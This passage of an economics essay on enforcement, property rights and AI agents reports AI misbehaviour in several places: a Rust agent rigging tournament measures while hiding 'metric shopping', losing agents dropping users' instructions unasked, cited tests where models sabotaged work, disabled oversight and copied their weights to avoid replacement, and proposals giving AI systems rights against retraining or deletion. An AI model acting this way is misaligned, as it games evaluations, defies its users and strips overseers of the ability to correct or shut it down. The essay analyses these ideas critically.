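Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that most of these results follow from the design, because a host that skips its checks will let crimes through. The table also shows that an honest host protected the agents just as well as three-way checking did, so shared checking is worth having only where the parties cannot trust the host. The researchers think this is usually the case, since outsiders cannot tell whether a host is cheating.

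Shared checking has its own weaknesses, which the study did not test. Because every action needs the other organisations' approval, a dishonest organisation could block honest work and demand payment to let it through. Two colluding organisations could probably convict an innocent agent belonging to the third, since they would be its only judges. Every organisation also holds a copy of every entry, so none can keep an agent's private data from the others.

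The design did not dictate how the agents would react. Agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest. Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents from the town, although the rules allowed it. The researchers had expected the wronged agents to stop filing reports that went nowhere, or to strike back.

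The researchers conclude that people cannot yet rely on agents to notice or correct a dishonest host. That may be right, but the agents had little chance to show otherwise. Their prompt said that the software refused to carry out crimes and that the record proved any crime that was reported. Both claims were false under the cheating host. Striking back was also pointless, because the host still blocked crimes by everyone else's agents.

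A better test would leave out the false reassurance, run for longer and let agents move to another host. If agents quickly left a host that cheated, competition might restrain hosts as it restrains ordinary firms. If they stayed, the case for shared checking would be much stronger. Researchers should also let two organisations collude, and count how many honest actions the two block and how many innocent agents they convict.

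### A king with twelve rounds to rule

Olson's argument predicts that an agent with the power to take everything will hold back if it has a long enough future. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game that comes close to testing this. Four copies of one model share a pool worth $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, and the game lasts at most twelve rounds. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool.

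In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second version, one agent is a boss, who has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. In the third, one agent is a king, who also chooses last and may take everything left. In the fourth, only the king sees how much the pool holds, and it can lie to the others about it. The table combines the results for six models, with five runs each.

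| Version | Runs that lasted all twelve rounds | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 27 of 30 | 11.5 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 |
| King | 7 of 30 | 4.5 |
| King who reports the size of the pool | 4 of 30 | 3.8 |

Most of these kings did worse than a far-sighted bandit would have. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 20 and leaves $60, which doubles to $120 for the next round. A king who takes the whole $75 earns 25, but only once, so restraint earns almost ten times as much over twelve rounds.

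Some kings behaved like stationary bandits. With GPT-4o, the pool survived every run of the third version. In the run Borah shows, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, as Olson's argument predicts for a ruler whose reign is about to end. But kings based on GPT-4o-mini took 96 percent of what was left, and the game ended in the first round. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run with a boss and none with a king.

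A long future is therefore not enough to restrain an agent that plans badly. Across eleven models, the pool tended to last for less time when the leader took more, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a king who takes everything in the first round has a very high average take and a very short game. Many of these models are old. The kings also protected nobody, so the game tests a ruler's restraint but not the value of its protection. Leaders did much better in Faulkner and colleagues' version of the fishing game, where they could propose limits but had no special power to take. Researchers could test whether this power explains the difference by giving the same leader the right to set limits in one version and the right to take in another.

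### Contests over who gets a right

Even an honest enforcer has to know whose claims to protect. Suppose a field yields 10 a year forever, which makes it worth 100 at an interest rate of 10 percent. Nobody owns it, and two neighbours compete for each year's crop. With decisiveness at 1, they use up 5 a year competing, which has a present value of 50. If the government announces that it will give one of them a permanent title, they compete for a prize worth 100 and use up 50 immediately.

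In this example, creating the title makes the waste happen sooner without reducing it. The title is worthwhile if the new owner then produces more, or if the government assigns it by a method that gives the neighbours less reason to fight, such as a lottery or an auction. How rights are assigned also affects who benefits. England's enclosure of common land may have made farming more efficient, but it also increased inequality.

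In countries with effective courts, people compete for rights mainly with lawsuits and lobbying instead of weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a contest success function for such disputes. When decisiveness is 1, the rightful claimant wins with probability

πψe1 / [πψe1 + (1 − π)(1 − ψ)e2],

where e1 and e2 are what the rightful claimant and the rival spend on their cases. The parameter ψ measures how much easier it is to produce evidence for the truth, and π is the judge's initial belief in the rightful claim. At 0.5, neither parameter favours either side.

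Suppose the claim is worth 100 and the judge is neutral. If the truth has no advantage (ψ = 0.5), the two sides together spend 50, and the rightful claimant wins half the time. If ψ = 0.9, they spend 18, and the rightful claimant wins 90 percent of the time. Good courts therefore reduce both wasteful spending and wrong decisions. But a judge with a strong initial bias against the rightful claimant (π = 0.1) cancels the advantage of truth, so the two sides again spend 50 and the rightful claimant wins half the time.

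One estimate puts persuasion of all kinds at up to 30 percent of American GDP in 2012. The figure includes some useful activity, because a lawsuit may uncover facts that help other people, and some persuasion informs its audience. Lobbying can also spread falsehoods, and Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples. Replacing force with argument reduces destruction, but the side with more money can still have an advantage.

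### A tournament with convenient rules

AI agents have already competed over the rules for assigning a right. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, copies of Mythos 5 held tournaments that compared how well programs in each language performed. In one, the agent told to use Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents told to use Go and TypeScript lost and gave up the codebase.

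The tournament was much less destructive than the sabotage and lockouts in other episodes. But the Rust agent gained its advantage by influencing the rules, as a company might lobby for a technical standard that suits its products. Speed may also have been the wrong measure, because a team that knows only TypeScript would struggle to maintain a program in Rust. The losing agents also gave up their instructions without asking the users who had given them. A person with authority over the codebase could have chosen the measures instead.

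Economists have a different principle for assigning rights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that when a contract can't cover everything, ownership should go to the party whose uncovered decisions most affect the joint result. If a shop's success depends mainly on how hard the shopkeeper works, for example, the shopkeeper, not the supplier, should own it. As AI agents make more of the decisions that contracts can't cover, this principle raises the question of whether they should own anything.

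### The case for property held by AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their argument concerns human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It covers systems that are about as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with their owners'. Under current law, a company owns such a system and everything the system earns. The company does best to shut down or retrain a system that pursues its own goals, so the system has a reason to resist.

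The table gives their illustrative payoffs, with the humans' payoff first. An attack means trying to disable the other side permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans do not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI system face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening to punish the AI system does not deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A contract not to attack does not help either, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it or no claimant to sue.

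Courts can, however, enforce small exchanges. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Each exchange benefits both sides, and a war would prevent future ones. The system also has to be able to own what it earns, or its developer could take the computing time back. Salib and Goldstein note that the law already lets corporations, which are also not human, make contracts and own property.

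Suppose peace lets each side gain an extra t a year from trade, and each values next year's gains at δ times this year's. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000, so keeping the peace is at least as good when t/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,000. With δ = 0.95, t has to be at least 100. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace stable in this example, but only if each side expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein hope for more, arguing that cooperation could become the dominant strategy, meaning each side's best choice whatever the other does.

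There is some evidence that AI systems resist changes to their goals. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models put mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight or copied what they believed to be their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These tests support the argument's premise but do not show that owning property would have changed the models' behaviour.

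### Objections to AI property

A powerful enough AI system might not need to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights may not restrain a system that could reliably overpower humanity. But they expect human work to remain valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. A system better than people at both medicine and gardening may still pay people to garden so that it can spend its own time on medicine.

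Comparative advantage explains why trading with people is better than leaving them alone, but not why it is better than taking their land and power stations. If the gains from trade in the example fell to 20 a year, they would be worth 400 in total, far less than the 2,000 from an attack. Humans who foresaw this might attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids such preventive wars, but their argument holds only while both sides expect trade to remain valuable.

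Trade could also make a dangerous system stronger. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe the "security externality of trade", a concern the political scientist Joanne Gowa has discussed. A country that trades with a potential enemy makes it richer and better able to buy weapons. In a model they cite, a sufficiently large country stops trading with a smaller rival for this reason. An AI system could similarly spend its earnings on more computing power, or pay people to protect it from being shut down.

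Others reply that rights can coexist with an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that shutting down a cooperative system through legal procedures may be easier than forcibly shutting down one that resists. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that courts already balance people's rights against one another, and that engineers can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanent harm, which they cannot do with a person. Both replies are reasonable if the system accepts the court's decision, but whether a powerful system would do so is disputed.

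*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. This would presumably prevent a developer from retraining or deleting a system without its consent. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would bring peace by itself. Such a right helps one side only by making the other worse off, so people would be tempted to break their promise not to shut systems down as those systems became more powerful.

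AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers the practical questions of which systems would get rights, how to count those systems, and whether companies could make money from building them. If every copy of a program had its own rights, a system could multiply its claims by copying itself, just as an owner can get around a quota by registering under many names.

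Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that an economy built on unfree AI labour would grow more slowly, as economies with slavery and serfdom did. This comparison is weak as long as developers can train a system to work hard without wages, which slaveholders could not do with people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret giving an AI system property rights as giving it a reward that depends on the final value of its work. A developer could train a system on such a reward without letting it own anything. But this works only if training gives the system the intended goals, and Salib and Goldstein's argument is about systems that did not acquire those goals.

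Property rights for AI systems would also depend on a restrained enforcer. If a government could confiscate an AI system's savings at will, the system would have little reason to prefer trade to conflict. Formal rights would then do as little for it as they did for Colombians who lost their land.

To test part of the argument, researchers could reward agents with computing time to spend on their own goals. In one version the operator could confiscate saved time, and in another the software would prevent this. The researchers would also vary the value of future trade and the chance that a takeover succeeds. If Salib and Goldstein are right, agents with secure savings and valuable trade should sabotage less and resist shutdown less. If agents cooperated only until a takeover became easy, the objection about powerful systems would gain support. The experiment could show whether the proposed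 mechanism works at all, but it could not settle how systems with far greater capabilities would behave.

### Rights held by the people who use agents

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not cover systems that people can reliably control. For such systems, a more immediate dispute is whether people may use their AI agents on other companies' platforms. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated agent do what the account holder may already do by hand. The agent owns nothing and cannot exceed the account holder's permissions, and the account holder can withdraw the authority at any time.

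Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. To illustrate them, suppose a user and an agent provider must invest 40 to build a shopping agent that produces 60 in benefits. The agent also causes 30 in privacy and security harm to others, but the provider can reduce that harm to 5 by spending another 5 on safeguards.

| Who controls access | Gain to user and provider | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
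| Platform | 0 (they do not invest) | 0 | 0 |
| User | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| User, if the agent is certified as safe | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Under platform control, the platform can wait until the agent exists and then demand half of the 60 for access. The user and the provider would get 30, less than the 40 they invested, so they don't build it. Under user control they build it, but they have no reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people. A certification rule requires the safeguards and stops the platform from refusing an agent that has them. Zhang and Xu reach similar conclusions in a more general model, though their simulations are illustrations, not estimates.

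They also think the best arrangement depends on the platform. User control is easier to defend for shopping than for messaging. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, a shopping agent could save users time comparing products, although Amazon has legitimate concerns about fraud and the load on its systems. In the dispute between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, an agent could read messages from people who never agreed to its presence.

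Certification creates another enforcer, because whoever sets the standard can exclude competitors. A platform that wrote the rules could choose tests that only its own agent would pass, much as the Rust agent chose measures that favoured Rust. The certifier should therefore be independent of platforms and agent providers, and should have to publish its reasons for refusing an agent.

Delegation rights would not solve Salib and Goldstein's problem, because withdrawing an agent's authority restrains it only if it accepts the withdrawal. But real platforms could provide evidence on these rights fairly soon. If similar platforms opened to certified agents at different times, researchers could compare fraud, privacy complaints and investment in agents before and after each change. They could also examine which agents platforms refuse. If platforms mostly block agents that compete with their own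 products but admit equally risky agents that do not, safety is probably not their main reason for wanting control.
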